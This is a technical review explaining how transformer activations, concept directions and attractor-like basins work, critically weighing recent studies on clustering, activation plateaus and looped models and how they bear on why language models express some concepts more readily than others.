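# Attractor states in neural activation space and why language models express some concepts more readily than others

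## Activations, attractors and the probability of a word

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. To get from the text to the probabilities, the network computes lists of numbers called activations. Each activation can be treated as the coordinates of a point, so researchers can study which activations lie close together, which directions separate them, and where a point ends up after someone nudges it. Since 2024, several groups have reported that activations gather in regions that resist such nudges, and that some of these regions match recognisable things, such as a language or a refusal to answer. Some of the papers call these regions attractors, a term from the mathematics of processes over time.

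Models also put some concepts into words much more readily than others, even when the opportunity is comparable. In some cases this may be because those concepts have large attractors. But how often a concept comes up is not enough to show this, because an activation still has to become a word, and other things besides attraction affect how likely that word is. Much of the evidence is also recent, coming largely from 2025 and 2026 preprints (papers that have not yet passed peer review) on open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets.

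### From text to activations

A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model replaces each token with a learned vector, its embedding. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each. In Gaperon, a sentence of 20 tokens is therefore 20 points in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and each point moves once at each layer.

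Every layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between positions in the text. Each of its several attention heads gives a weight to the current position and to every earlier one, and the weights sum to 1. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write a head's output as a weighted sum of the activations at those positions, multiplied by a learned matrix. The weights depend on how well the current activation matches the activation at each of these positions, so they change from text to text even though the learned matrices stay the same.

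The feedforward sublayer, also called the MLP, works on each position separately, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states formally. The sublayer multiplies the activation by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Ferrando and colleagues report that this arithmetic can be read as a memory. Each column of the first matrix detects a pattern, and the strength of the match determines how much of a corresponding vector the second matrix contributes. For example, a unit might respond to text about harbours and contribute a vector that makes "ship" more likely, although real units are seldom this simple.

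Neither sublayer replaces the activation. Both add to it:

new activation = old activation + attention output + feedforward output

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum at each position the residual stream and treat it as a channel through which all layers communicate. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. Addition alone would carry a disturbance introduced at layer 10 to the end unchanged, so an attractor can shrink the disturbance only if later layers add something that points against it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components write the negative of what they read, and suggested that these components might clear out old information.

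A concept direction is a direction in activation space along which one can read or change the presence of a concept. It is usually found by subtracting the average activation over one set of texts from the average over another. For example, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, averaged the activations at layer 16 over English Wikipedia documents, did the same for Chinese ones, and took the difference. Adding a multiple of that vector to an activation while the model runs is called steering. A weakness of this method is that the vector contains everything that distinguishes the two sets of documents on average, and Chinese and English Wikipedia differ in subject matter as well as language.

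### From an activation to a word

After the last layer, the model rescales the activation to a standard size and multiplies it by the output matrix, or unembedding, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called its logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes these steps in one line. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) expresses a single word's logit as the dot product of the final activation and that word's vector. The logit is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way, and zero when they are at right angles.

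The model predicts the next token from the activation at the last position, because only that position has access to the entire text so far. This activation is a sum, so its product with a word's vector is also a sum. One can therefore work out how much each attention head or feedforward sublayer contributed to the logit of "ship", though the rescaling complicates the calculation.

Softmax turns logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

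probability of a token = e^(its logit) ÷ sum of e^(logit) over all tokens

Adding 2 to one token's logit while leaving the others unchanged multiplies that token's odds by e², or about 7.4. The odds are the token's probability divided by the combined probability of all other tokens. A token at 1% has odds of 1 to 99, or 0.0101. Multiplying by 7.4 gives 0.0746, which is a probability of about 7%. The same addition to the logit takes a token from 50% to 88%, but one at 0.01% only to 0.07%. So a word's logit can rise a lot and the word will still rarely appear if its probability started low enough.

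Small probabilities add up over a long text. If a word has a 0.1% chance of appearing at each position, independently of the others, it appears at least once in 200 tokens about 18% of the time. Adding 2 to its logit at every position raises that to about 77%. In real text the probability varies between positions and the positions are not independent, but the calculation explains why a modest shift in logits can produce a noticeable verbal habit.

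Concepts also don't correspond one-to-one with tokens. "Sea", "ocean" and their Chinese counterparts express much the same concept, some words take several tokens, and a paragraph can be about the sea without naming it. To measure how readily a model expresses a concept, researchers must decide which words count, and those who decide differently may rank the same concepts differently.

### States, maps and attractors

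A state is a complete description of a system at one moment. A map is a rule that turns each state into the next. A fixed point is a state that the map leaves unchanged, and an attractor is a state, or a set of states, that the system approaches from many starting points when the map is applied repeatedly. The basin of an attractor is the region of starting points that lead to it. A marble balanced on top of an upturned bowl is at a fixed point but not at an attractor, because the slightest touch makes it roll away.

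One small map has nearly all the features that matter here. Its state is a single number x, and each step replaces x with

0.5x + 0.5 tanh(3x)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. From 0.1 the successive values are 0.20, 0.36, 0.58, 0.76 and 0.87, and they go on towards a fixed point at about 0.995, or roughly 1. From −0.1 the same values appear with a minus sign and approach about −1. Zero is a fixed point as well, but an unstable one. It is the boundary between two basins, which are the positive and the negative numbers.

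One step of the map multiplies a small gap between neighbouring states by roughly the size of the slope there. The gap shrinks (contraction) if that size is below 1 and widens (expansion) if it is above 1. In the toy map, the slope is 2 at zero, falls to 1 at x = ±0.38, and is about 0.5 near each attractor. If a state resting near 1 is pushed down to 0.7, it climbs back, reaching 0.84 after one step and 0.91 after two. If it is pushed past zero, it moves to the other attractor and stays there.

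A map that shrinks the distance between any two states by some fixed factor cannot have two attracting points. If it had two fixed points, one step would leave both in place and the distance between them unchanged, but the map must shrink that distance. A system with several basins must therefore push states apart somewhere between them. So a claim that activations have several concept basins needs evidence of stretching at the borders, as well as evidence that activations draw together.

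The best-known system in which attractors do something useful is the network that the physicist John Hopfield published in 1982. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics in part for it. Yampolskaya and Mehta (2025), in *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology*, give the version in which each of N units has the value +1 or −1. To store a set of patterns, one sets the coupling between units i and j to

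Jᵢⱼ = (1/N) × sum over the stored patterns of ξᵢξⱼ

where ξᵢ is the value of unit i in a pattern. Units that mostly agree across the patterns get a positive coupling, and units that mostly disagree get a negative one. For recall, the network repeatedly picks a unit, adds up the values of the other units weighted by their couplings, and gives the unit the sign of the result. Hopfield also defined an energy,

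E = −½ × sum over i and j of xᵢ Jᵢⱼ xⱼ

and showed that no update can raise it. The state moves downhill until it reaches the bottom of a valley, and the stored patterns lie at such bottoms as long as there are few of them compared with the number of units.

A network of five units that stores the single pattern +1, −1, +1, +1, −1 can repair a copy in which the third unit has been changed to −1. If no unit is coupled to itself, the weighted sum at the third unit is 0.8, so the next update there sets it back to +1. At each of the other units the sum has the same sign as the stored value, so they don't change. The repair lowers the energy from −0.4 to −2. *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (Nobel Committee for Physics, 2024) gives the example of a misspelled word, where the network starts from the wrong spelling and moves to the nearest stored one.

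Hopfield networks also have stable states that training did not store. Yampolskaya and Mehta describe these spurious attractors, the most common of which are blends of an odd number of stored patterns. Finding a stable state in a Hopfield network or a language model therefore does not prove that training stored anything there. Newer Hopfield networks replace the sign function with a softmax, which makes their update similar to the computation in an attention head. In a continuous-time version, a unit moves only part of the way towards its new value at any moment. The toy map has the same form, since x moves halfway towards tanh(3x) at each step and tanh is a smooth version of the sign function.

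### What "attractor" can mean in a transformer

Writers on language models claim attractors in three processes, and the word fits them unequally well.

Two models can talk to each other over many turns, or one model can keep rewriting its own last answer. In either case, the state is the latest message or the whole conversation, and one step is a complete reply. The weights stay the same, and nothing in principle limits the number of steps. *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (Chytas and Singh, 2026) mentions earlier work in which repeated paraphrasing ended in a cycle of two versions, each a paraphrase of the other. If many starting texts end in such cycles, the cycles are attractors in the strict sense.

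When a model generates text token by token, the state is the text so far, and each step runs the model and appends a token. The weights again stay the same between steps. But the text only gets longer, so it never returns to an earlier state, and the program usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A claim about attractors therefore has to be about some feature of the text, such as its topic or a recurring phrase.

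Most research on activation space, however, concerns passage through the layers, where the strict definition of an attractor does not apply. The state is an activation and each step is one layer. Each layer has its own weights, so the map changes at every step, and the process ends after about 32 steps. The strict definition depends on long-run behavior, which a process with a fixed number of steps does not have. Mathematicians have definitions for maps that change from step to step, but those also require an unlimited number of steps. In the toy map, a value that starts at 0.001 roughly doubles at each step and reaches only 0.03 after five steps. It lies in the basin of +1, but if the process stopped there, it would not be near either attractor.

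Attention complicates this because the activations at one position also depend on those at earlier positions. In some experiments, Finlayson and colleagues removed all context except a beginning-of-text marker, largely to isolate the effect of the feedforward sublayers.

They replaced the question about the long run with one that can be answered for a finite network. They drew a circle through a given activation, centred on the origin, so that every point on it was a vector of the same length. They then passed the points through a block of several layers and measured how fast the output moved as the angle changed. The layers pack nearby activations together where the output moves slowly and spread them out where it moves fast. In this operational sense, a basin is a slow stretch of the circle, and they call the fast stretch between two basins a barrier.

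The toy map shows why this is a reasonable substitute. After four steps, all starting points between 0.5 and 1.5 have moved to between 0.95 and 1.03, so a gap of 1 has shrunk to less than 0.1. Over the same four steps, the starting points −0.1 and 0.1 have moved apart to −0.76 and 0.76. A graph of end point against starting point would show two nearly flat sections with a steep slope between them, which is enough to identify both basins without running the map forever.

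The operational sense is still weaker. Finlayson and colleagues look mainly at relative expansion, so a region can count as a basin because its surroundings stretch more, even if the layers do not bring its points closer together. Flat shelves show that many slightly different activations lead to similar results a few layers later, but not whether those activations settle into a final state. For the passage through layers, a basin is best read as a region that later layers compress and hold apart from others.

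Chytas and Singh use the word "attractor" more loosely. They hypothesize that, for any one concept, the layers act roughly like a single contraction applied repeatedly, and they usually estimate the concept's attractor by averaging the activations of prompts about it at a chosen layer. Evidence of attraction has to come from the distances between the prompts' activations, not from the average alone, because any set of vectors has an average whether or not anything drew them together. Since a contraction has only one fixed point, they also need a separate map for each concept, which leaves unexplained how the model's single set of layers sends different prompts to different places.

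### Four reasons why a concept may come easily

Suppose a model's final activation contains an amount c of some concept direction d, and a word for that concept has the vector u in the output matrix. Setting the rescaling aside,

logit of the word = c × (d · u) + everything else

where d · u measures how far the two directions agree. At least four different things can make this logit high.

A large or strongly held basin helps c reach its usual value reliably, because many starting activations lie in the concept's basin or later layers return disturbed ones to it. Basin size seems to vary. Finlayson and colleagues compared English, Chinese and Greek in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and found that English, the predominant language in training, had by far the largest basin. But a model need not produce a word for a concept it represents reliably. For example, it can represent for pages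 that a text is in English without producing the word "English".

The factor d · u determines how strongly a concept's activation affects a word's logit. With c at 4 and d · u at 0.5, the concept adds 2 to the logit and multiplies the word's odds by 7.4. With d · u at 0.1, it adds only 0.4 and multiplies the odds by 1.5. If the two directions are orthogonal, the concept adds nothing to the logit, however large c is. A concept in a middle layer affects words less directly, because later layers may or may not turn it into something that points towards a word.

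Some words are probable for reasons that have little to do with the concept, and these reasons belong to "everything else". The simplest is a preference for certain word pairs, learned in training. Elhage and colleagues considered a transformer with no layers, which can only predict the next token from the current one. The best it can do is learn how often each token follows each other token. Larger models keep this direct path alongside their layers, and it helps to represent facts such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack", which don't require a basin.

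The context can also supply support. When a word or its subject has already come up, attention can carry information from the earlier position to the current one, which may raise c or increase the word's logit directly. In small models that had only attention sublayers, Elhage and colleagues traced part of this ability to "induction heads", which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and favour the token that followed it. The weights do not change, and the support ends when the earlier text is no longer in the context. Researchers distinguish this working memory from parametric memory, which is the information stored in the weights.

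A rise of 2 in a logit has the same effect on the output whichever of these causes produced it, so counting words in a model's output cannot tell the causes apart. Their effects also interact. If an earlier mention raises c from 4 to 6, the word's odds grow by a further factor of 2.7 when d · u is 0.5, but only 1.2 when it is 0.1. How much the context helps therefore depends on how good the path already was, so there may be no definite answer to what share of a verbal habit comes from the basin.

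## Do prompts about one concept converge as they pass through the layers?

Prompts about one subject end up close together in the middle and later layers of a language model, even when they share few words. It is much less clear that the layers attract them to a common state, because activations can gather for other reasons.

The main evidence that prompts about one concept converge comes from Chytas and Singh. They ran 28 prompts through Llama 3.1 8B, seven for each of four fictional worlds: Harry Potter, *The Lord of the Rings*, Narnia and Star Wars. "Who is Gandalf the Grey?" and "What is the significance of Mount Doom?" share only the words "is" and "the", but at layer 24 of 32 their activations lie close together and apart from those of the other worlds. Other families of concepts group most clearly at other layers, with works of literature at 18, programming languages at 19 and natural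 languages at 27. The layers also vary between models. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, programming languages group at layer 22 and literature at 23, the reverse of their order in Llama.

A cluster that is clearest at layer 24 is a little odd for an attractor, because a state that reaches an attractor stays there. The two questions need different answers, but the model would give them the same next-word probabilities if their activations at the last position were identical after the final layer. So either the differences remain within the cluster or later layers restore them.

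### Close in distance or close in angle

Chytas and Singh describe the convergence as a fall in distance. The average distance between pairs of prompts about a concept should be far smaller at the chosen layer than at layer 0, where the model has only looked up the embeddings. To choose the layer, they calculate

separation = average distance between the centres of different concepts − average distance of prompts from their own centre

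where a centre is the average activation of one concept's prompts. They pick the layer at which this number is largest. Some layer always comes out on top in such a comparison, so the existence of a best layer is not evidence of anything.

For this second calculation they use cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths. Length matters here because activations grow from layer to layer, as Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) found in *Transformer Dynamics* when they recorded the same Llama model's activations on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. This growth increases ordinary distances, so if the distances between prompts fall anyway, the layers must be contracting something. Chytas and Singh report that these distances do fall, but they give no figures and don't correct for length.

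Cosine similarity can mislead in the other direction, by rising when activations get no closer together. Take two activations with only two coordinates, (1, 0) and (0, 1). They are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0, and the distance between them is 1.41. If a layer adds (5, 5) to both, they become (6, 5) and (5, 6). Their cosine similarity rises to 0.98, but the distance is still 1.41.

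Transformer layers could easily make prompts cluster by angle without removing any differences between them, since the layers work by addition. For example, if an attention head added the same "Harry Potter" vector to every prompt that contains a name from the books, those prompts would form a tight cluster. The cluster would still affect the model's computation, because each sublayer in Llama rescales the activation before using it, and the shared part dominates after rescaling. But if one of these activations were displaced, the displacement would keep its full size, whereas an attractor would shrink it.

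The t-SNE plot of the 28 prompts can't establish whether they converge. This kind of plot arranges high-dimensional points on a page so that near neighbours stay near. It is good evidence that a prompt's closest neighbours are mostly about the same world, since by chance the nearest neighbour would be from the same world only 6 times in 27. But t-SNE doesn't preserve the sizes of groups or the distances between them, so a tight cluster on the page may be a loose group in the model. The plot also doesn't show whether the prompts were further apart at layer 0. And although the prompts share few words, names such as "Gandalf" and "Mount Doom" must often occur together in the training text, so the model may group the prompts by word association alone.

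A larger test used a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. Chytas and Singh took a model that other researchers had trained on these authors, stored the average layer-24 activation for each author they wanted to block, and withheld any response whose activation was similar enough to a stored one. When they blocked a tenth of the authors, this method caught more than 90% of the questions about them and did little damage to the model's other answers. This is better evidence of clustering than the plot because it involves many more prompts and a measurable result. However, questions about one author probably tend to repeat the author's name, and a detector works whenever activations are similar, whatever the cause.

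### What the average contains

Chytas and Singh also multiplied each world's average activation by the output matrix to find the tokens with the highest logits. For Harry Potter, these included "Hogwarts", "wizard", "London" and the pound sign. For *The Lord of the Rings*, they included "Tolkien", "Auckland" and "NZ", which the researchers link to where the films were shot. Some of these tokens appear in none of the prompts, so the averages must contain associations from training. The averages also point towards particular words eight layers before the end of the model.

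The average for Narnia, however, favours "Tolkien" as well as "Aslan", and Tolkien didn't write the Narnia books. An average contains everything its prompts have in common, which here may include British fantasy in general or the question format. Subtracting the average of the other worlds would remove some of this shared content.

Averaging can also go wrong when a concept has more than one cluster. English sentences from two datasets with different styles formed two clusters, and Python programs split into object-oriented and procedural ones. Chytas and Singh tested the effect of ignoring such splits with an arithmetic task. They gave the model a number followed by an arrow and added an average activation over examples of one operation, such as subtracting 2. For three-digit numbers, the average over all examples of subtracting 2 produced the right answer 19% of the time. An average over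 only three-digit examples reached 43%, and even an average over two-digit examples did better than the general one, at 27%. The general average may fall between the clusters, where no ordinary prompt's activations fall.

Chytas and Singh treat these splits as signs of a nested, fractal-like structure. They may be right, but the splits also make it hard to decide what the attractor of a concept is. If English has one cluster per dataset, the clusters may belong to styles of text rather than to English. A region can also be curved rather than a blob around its centre. *Meandering on Manifolds*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that the activation of Llama 3.1 8B, recorded at the end of each sentence of a short story, moved along a curved surface as the story's emotions changed. The average of points on a curved surface can lie off the surface, just as the centre of a ring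 is not on the ring.

### One contraction for each concept

To explain the clusters, Chytas and Singh borrow the theory of iterated function systems, which mathematicians use to generate fractals by applying a few contractions again and again. In practice they use one contraction per concept. It has the form

φ(v) = Mv + t

where v is an activation, M is a matrix that shortens every vector, and t is a fixed shift. With single numbers in place of vectors, M = 0.5 and t = 3 would take 0 to 3, then 4.5, then 5.25, and on towards 6. Any other starting number would approach 6 too. For each concept, they look for the M, the t and the number of repetitions that carry the prompts' activations at layer 0 as close as possible to their actual activations at layer 24.

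Such a map will fit any tight cluster, whatever produced it. If M is zero and t is the average of the cluster, φ sends every prompt to the average, and the error is the spread of the cluster. The full M is also extremely flexible, since in Llama it has about 17 million entries (4,096 × 4,096), while seven prompts supply only 28,672 numbers to fit. A stricter test would apply the map to new prompts, or check whether running it half as many times gives the activations at an intermediate layer.

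Contraction has a deeper problem as an explanation for several clusters. By a theorem that Stefan Banach published in 1922, a contraction has a single fixed point and draws all states towards it at a guaranteed rate. If one application multiplies every distance by at most s, then n applications leave any two states at no more than sⁿ times their original distance. Suppose each of 24 layers shrank all distances by 10%. Two questions about Middle-earth would end up at about 8% of their original distance, but so would a question about Middle-earth and one about Star Wars. Giving each layer its own contraction doesn't help, since the distances still shrink at every step.

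For clusters to form in a finite number of layers, a model has to shrink the distances between prompts about different concepts less than the distances between prompts about the same concept. It also has to expand distances between attractors if there are several, as the toy map does. Chytas and Singh don't test for either condition. They use a separate map for each concept and choose which map to apply to each prompt, so they assume the separation between concepts.

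They suggest that some concepts may need a richer system with several contractions, but this runs into the same difficulty because such a system also has a single attractor. That attractor can consist of many separate pieces, but the piece in which a point lands depends on which contractions act on it last, not on where it started, so something still has to determine which contractions are applied.

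The prompts "Who is Gandalf the Grey?" and "How can I find the longest non-repeating substring in Python?" both end with a question mark, so at layer 0 of a transformer the last position holds exactly the same vector in both. Any function of that vector alone would give the same output for both prompts. Attention can make the vectors differ in later layers by bringing in information from the rest of the text, such as "Gandalf" or "Python".

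So the last position is better described as a process with an outside input. Even if the layers contract everything at that position, the input can give each prompt its own destination, so Banach's theorem no longer implies that all prompts end at the same point. But prompts about Middle-earth would then come together because their other words supply similar information, rather than because the layers had erased a difference between their starting points.

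### Pushing an activation off its path

A direct test of attraction is to move an activation and see whether it comes back. Fernando and Guitchounts tried this in Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded the activation at the last token before every attention and feedforward sublayer, which gives 64 states per text. They used the two directions along which these states varied most as the axes of a map. With the prompt "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." they replaced the activation at one layer with a point on this map, let the model continue, and followed the result through the next 12 sublayers. They typically repeated this for a grid of 100 points.

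Activations displaced at layers 7, 15 and 23 tended to return towards their undisturbed path. Those displaced at layer 0 often ended up far from it, and those displaced at layer 31 recovered even less. But in a conference abstract later the same year, Fernando and Guitchounts describe a result they call preliminary, in which activations were pulled back towards their original states at layers 0 and 7 but moved elsewhere at later layers. The two accounts agree only about layer 7.

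The method is also rough. A point on the map has two coordinates and an activation has 4,096, so the researchers had to fill in the rest with average values. This removes most of what the activation contained about the prompt, and Fernando and Guitchounts note that the method may not show how a model responds to subtler changes. They also judged the return on the same flat map, where two activations can coincide and still differ in thousands of other directions. The map's axes came from all layers at once, so they probably reflect depth in the network at least as much as the content of the text. An activation might then return to the usual path simply because later layers add much the same large vectors to every activation.

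Chytas and Singh cite Fernando and Guitchounts's work in support of convergence to different attractors. But Fernando and Guitchounts used a single prompt in the displacement test, and they expected to see a return to the average path of all texts. A pull towards a path that all texts share would not explain why prompts about Narnia and Star Wars end up in different places.

Their other measurements don't suggest that activations settle as they pass through the layers. An activation approaching a fixed point changes less from one layer to the next, but in Llama the changes get larger, especially in the last third of the layers. Successive activations still become more similar in direction, because the length of the vector grows even faster than the size of the changes.

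### Why attention draws tokens together

Mathematicians have proved that attention can produce clusters, in a simplified model. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, treat the n tokens of a text as points on a sphere in d dimensions and treat depth as continuous time. In the simplest version, the point xᵢ moves along the sphere towards

sum over j of wᵢⱼxⱼ, with wᵢⱼ proportional to e^(β xᵢ · xⱼ)

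The weights for each i add up to 1, and a larger β concentrates them on the most similar tokens. Every weight is positive, so each token always moves towards a weighted average of all the tokens. If there are only two tokens, they approach each other along the shorter arc until they meet, unless they start at exactly opposite points.

In three or more dimensions, tokens eventually cluster for any value of β, apart from exceptional starting positions. They cluster exponentially fast when the number of dimensions, d, is at least the number of tokens, n. Real models often meet this condition. For example, Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, and many texts have fewer tokens than that.

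Real transformers break most of the simplified model's other assumptions. The simplified model has no feedforward sublayers. It lets every token attend to every other, while in a model that predicts text, tokens attend only to earlier ones. It also runs forever with the same matrices, which no ordinary transformer does. Keeping the points on a sphere matters too. An earlier paper by the same group, *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023), shows that without any rescaling the tokens can diverge to infinity in some or all directions.

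These theorems also concern clustering among tokens within one text, while Chytas and Singh compare separate prompts that never attend to each other. If attention pulled all of a text's tokens to a single point, the model would lose the differences between the words. The theorems make it plausible that attention generally tends to draw activations together, but they don't show that each concept has its own attractor.

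### Models that repeat the same layers

Some language models do apply the same map again and again. In a looped, or recurrent-depth, model a group of layers runs many times before the model produces a token, so one can look for fixed points in the literal sense. An example is Huginn, which has 3.5 billion weights and which Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) present in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. Two layers first turn the text into a set of vectors, e. Four core layers then start from a random state and repeatedly compute

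new state = R(e, old state)

Two more layers turn the final state into next-token probabilities. With 32 repetitions, a token effectively passes through 132 layers. The researchers varied the number of repetitions at random during training, but the training objective did not require the state to settle.

Geiping and colleagues ran the core 128 times on a few texts and used the final state as an approximate limit. At many tokens the state converged. At others it orbited, as at the "3" in a maths problem about a 3-egg omelette, or slid steadily in one direction, as at the word "wrong" in another text. The same kinds of path appeared when they restarted the core from different random states. This is much closer to the strict definition of an attractor than anything in Llama, since many starting points lead to the same long-run behaviour under a fixed map.

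Orbits seem to be rare. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, classified every token in the test questions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. In Huginn, only about 0.02% of the tokens failed to reach a fixed point. This rose to 0.14% when they put the questions after the long description of an AI persona that Geiping and colleagues had used for their pictures of orbits. But the criterion for a fixed point was fairly loose. A token counted as settled if its state had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with the final state in 90% of the loops, so an orbit that stayed within about 18 degrees of the final state could count as a fixed point. Blayney and colleagues chose the thresholds by eye and warn that the exact percentages depend on them.

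Blayney and colleagues also used ordinary distances to compare four looped models. Huginn, Parcae and a converted Llama with 1 billion weights converged quickly, while Ouro kept drifting. In the models that converged, the state still changed from layer to layer inside the loop. If the whole block of layers returns a state to itself, the state after each layer is also the same on every pass, so the activation repeats a fixed circuit with a separate resting point for each layer.

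Ouro differs from the other three in that it doesn't receive the text again at every pass. Blayney and colleagues explain why this matters by splitting one pass into parts:

new state = A × old state + B × e + nonlinear part

Without the nonlinear part, the state converges only if the spectral radius of A is below 1. The spectral radius is the factor by which each multiplication by A eventually stretches or shrinks a vector. In the converted Llama it is 0.48, which would reduce a gap between two states to roughly 3% of its size in five passes. Without the repeated input, the old state passes through unchanged, so the factor is 1 and the linear part doesn't shrink the gap. The same is true of the residual stream in an ordinary transformer.

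They also tested this by training small versions of Parcae with the factor set by hand. At 0.25, the model stayed stable for up to 128 passes, although training had used at most 16. At 1, its activations kept growing, and its predictions got worse beyond the depths used in training. An untrained network with Ouro's arrangement of rescaling steps was unstable even with the repeated input, so repeating the input does not always ensure stability. In another untrained network, without the repeated input, cosine similarity was misleading in the same way as in the example with (5, 5). It suggested convergence while the activation grew without limit.

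Small steps can also be mistaken for convergence. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) counts a token in Huginn as converged when its state changes by less than 2% in one pass. By that measure, tokens settle at different depths, and later tokens can settle before earlier ones. But a state that grew by 1.9% at every pass would also count as converged, even though it would double in size after 37 passes. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) reviews work in which looped models kept moving even after their steps had become small, and notes that nobody yet knows whether orbits do useful computation or just decay slowly.

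Even a perfect fixed point in a looped model belongs to one token in one text, because e is different for every text. Two questions about Middle-earth therefore have different fixed points. Geiping et al. and Blayney et al. followed individual tokens and did not group texts by concept, so we can't tell from their results whether those points are close together or far apart.

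## How later layers absorb small disturbances

When researchers move an activation a little, the model's output often hardly changes, but it changes abruptly once the move is large enough. The range over which the output hardly changes is called an activation plateau, or stable region. Researchers look for plateaus by moving an activation in small steps and recording the effect of each step. Fernando and Guitchounts could not have seen one because they overwrote most of an activation at once.

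### The basic experiment

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) studied the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, which has 12 layers. They ran a ten-token text through the first layer and took the activation at the last position. They shifted this activation in a chosen direction, ran the other 11 layers on the shifted activation, and compared the next-token probabilities with those from the undisturbed run. Repeating this with larger and larger shifts gives a curve of output change against shift size.

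In one version they rotated the activation, which keeps its length constant:

moved activation = cos θ × a + sin θ × |a| × u

Here a is the original activation, |a| is its length, u is a unit vector perpendicular to a, and θ is the angle between the original and new activations. The activation is unchanged at 0° and points the opposite way at 180°.

The change in output was measured by the KL divergence, which is zero when the disturbance leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. It takes the logarithm of each token's old probability divided by its new one, then averages the results, weighted by the old probabilities. With natural logarithms, a divergence of 0.5 means that a token the undisturbed model would have picked typically keeps about 61% of its probability.

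For activations from real text, the divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. It rose immediately for artificial activations drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found that real activations also had flatter plateaus than activations they built from feature directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits each activation into a few components.

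A 40° turn is a large disturbance. Giglemiani and colleagues give the typical length of an activation at this layer as about 56, so the turn moves it by about 38. Activations from unrelated texts are about 40 apart on average. An activation can therefore move almost as far as the typical distance between unrelated texts with little effect on the output, if the direction is random.

The toy map from the start of the report shows how sharply a plateau can end. As the starting point moves from −1 to 1, 88% of the change in the position reached after four steps happens in the middle fifth of that range.

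### The doubt about sensitive directions

Heimersheim and Mendel also reported that a real activation left its plateau sooner when they moved it towards another text's activation than when they moved it towards a random point. This would suggest that the model responds more to meaningful directions than to random ones.

A few months later, Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in the comparison. The direction from activation a to activation b is b − a, so moving along it removes some of a as well as adding some of b. Removing something the text contains may matter more than adding something new. They therefore used the difference between two other activations, b − c, and averaged the effects over about 2 million tokens.

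With these directions, which don't subtract a, differences between real activations changed the output about as much as differences between artificial ones. The subtraction alone doesn't explain why the original real direction had a larger effect, because both original directions included it. Still, Heimersheim added a note to the 2024 report saying that he had become less confident in that result. The plateaus don't depend on this comparison, because he and Mendel found them by applying the same kind of random move to real and artificial starting points.

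### Stable regions between two texts

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, went from one real activation all the way to another. They took the activations A and B of two prompts after the first layer and fed the model

A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α between 0 and 1. They plotted how far the final activation had moved, as a share of its movement at α = 1. If the output changed evenly along the way, the plot would be a straight line.

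In Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, Janiak and colleagues moved from "The house at the end of the street was very" to the same sentence ending in "was in". The curve stayed flat, jumped, and went flat again. But between "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the version ending in "dust", the curve was nearly straight. They infer that the first pair lies in two stable regions and the second pair in one, and that the regions correspond to differences in meaning.

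The examples are weak evidence for that last claim. There are only three pairs of each kind, and the pairs described as dissimilar swap "very" for "in", "was" for "had", or "her" for "him". Both versions of the first sentence are about the same house. They differ most in which words can come next, and the model's top prediction is "quiet" after "very" but "a" after "in". So the boundaries in these examples may separate different next-word predictions rather than different concepts.

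Janiak and colleagues tested the effect of training more broadly, using 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books. They measured the steepest slope of each curve, which is 1 for a straight line. Models with random weights gave nearly straight lines. The curves became steeper during training, and the steepening levelled off earlier in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B, two open models with 1 and 7 billion weights. The researchers also coloured a flat slice through three real activations according to the output. Training turned a smooth blend of colours into solid patches with sharp borders.

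Larger models also had steeper curves, though depth may account for some of that difference, since OLMo-7B has 32 layers and OLMo-1B has 16. The pattern also held in several other model families, but Janiak and colleagues name Google's Gemma as a notable exception and don't say why.

### Where the plateaus arise

In GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, plateaus form gradually. Each layer flattens the two plateaus a little more and steepens the step between them. The effect depends mostly on the number of layers between the disturbance and the measurement, although early layers contribute somewhat more than late ones. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, therefore disturb an early layer and measure near the end of the model.

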